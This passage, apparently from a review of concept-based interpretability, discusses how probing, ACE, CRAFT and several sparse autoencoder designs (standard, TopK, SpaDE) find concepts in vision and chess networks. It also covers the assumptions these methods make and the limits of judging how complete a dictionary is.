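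In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested another chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, for human concepts such as control of the centre and knight outposts. They could read these concepts from early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. They interpret this as a drift towards representations alien to people. The deeper layers might instead hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, and a test for listed concepts alone can't distinguish these explanations.

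### What each method assumes about concepts

Extraction methods need no list of names, but each assumes that concepts take a certain form. ACE can find only what fits inside a segment of a photograph, so it would miss an "Elsewhere" concept or the lighting of a whole scene. CRAFT works from crops and adds up parts, so it is poorly suited to finding concepts that depend on layout or on the absence of something.

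Hindupur and colleagues worked out what different sparse autoencoders assume about how a layer represents concepts. In the standard type, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. Suppose small, medium and large wheels lie at 1, 2 and 3 along one line in a layer. A single flat boundary can separate the small or the large wheels from the rest, but not the medium ones. TopK autoencoders have more flexible boundaries but use the same number of directions for every input, although some concepts may need more directions than others.

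They tested both predictions on artificial data. The first test used clusters of points in two dimensions and gave each entry an F1 score, which is 1 if the entry is active for every point of a concept and for nothing else. The standard autoencoder reached 1 for a concept that a flat boundary could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that it couldn't. The second test used five concepts that each had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when it was allowed more active directions than the concept had dimensions.

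Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, which activates an entry according to how close the input is to a stored example. It scored 1 for both concepts in the first test. A 200-entry SpaDE dictionary for DINOv2's activations on ten ImageNet classes had entries that perfectly matched four of the classes, including French horns and gas pumps. This comparison uses class names as the correct answers, so it favours an entry for whole gas pumps over entries for their hoses and dials. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and its entries can become too specialised.

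The choice of method affects what a researcher can discover, much as the choice of list does in network dissection. People can read a list and notice that "shop window" is missing, but it is much harder to notice that a method can't represent concepts of a certain shape.

After building their dictionary, Fel, Wang and colleagues came to doubt the usual assumption that concepts are nearly independent directions. If they were, the dictionary's entries should be nearly at right angles to each other, but many formed tight clusters, and some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in opposite directions. They suggest that a concept may instead be a region around a typical example, such as a rabbit among animals or brown among colours, with each patch combining several such regions.

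### Different runs and different dictionary sizes

Ordinary sparse autoencoders can also find different features when researchers train them again on the same activations. To reduce this, Fel, Wang and colleagues required every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, which keeps the dictionary close to what the model computes. This makes the results more repeatable, but they can still be wrong if the method's assumptions don't hold.

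The number of entries is also the researcher's choice. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, use the directions from sparse autoencoders as CAVs, so they don't need example images of each concept. They found that larger dictionaries contain more specific concepts than smaller ones. A small dictionary might have one entry for sleeves, while a larger one has separate entries for long, short and puffed sleeves. The 32,000 directions found in DINOv2 are therefore not a count of its features.

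This is why we can't use a large dictionary to determine how complete a human list is. Coverage of a list changes whenever someone adds or removes entries. The completeness score has a firmer reference point, the network's own accuracy, but it covers only what matters for one task. A feature that isn't used to tell 50 animals apart could be missing without lowering the score. Rebuilt variance covers the whole layer regardless of the task, but gives little weight to rare features. If a feature is active in one image out of 10,000, leaving it out hardly changes the total, even if it determines the network's answer for that image.

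Large dictionaries also have far more entries than people can examine. A person who spent one minute on each of 32,000 directions would need 533 hours, or more than 13 working weeks, for one layer of one model. Testing whether people can predict each entry's activity would cost about $114,000, at the cost per unit that Zimmermann and colleagues estimated for GoogLeNet, and would not name any of the entries.

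Automatic labelling takes less human work, but the labels are again limited by the models that write them. Researchers also return to human lists of concepts to check the results. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, Klotz and colleagues (2026) evaluated sparse autoencoders against annotated concepts in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Such a check can show whether a dictionary contains the concepts people have already labelled, but the annotations include nothing to match an entry for something unlabelled, such as an "Elsewhere" direction.
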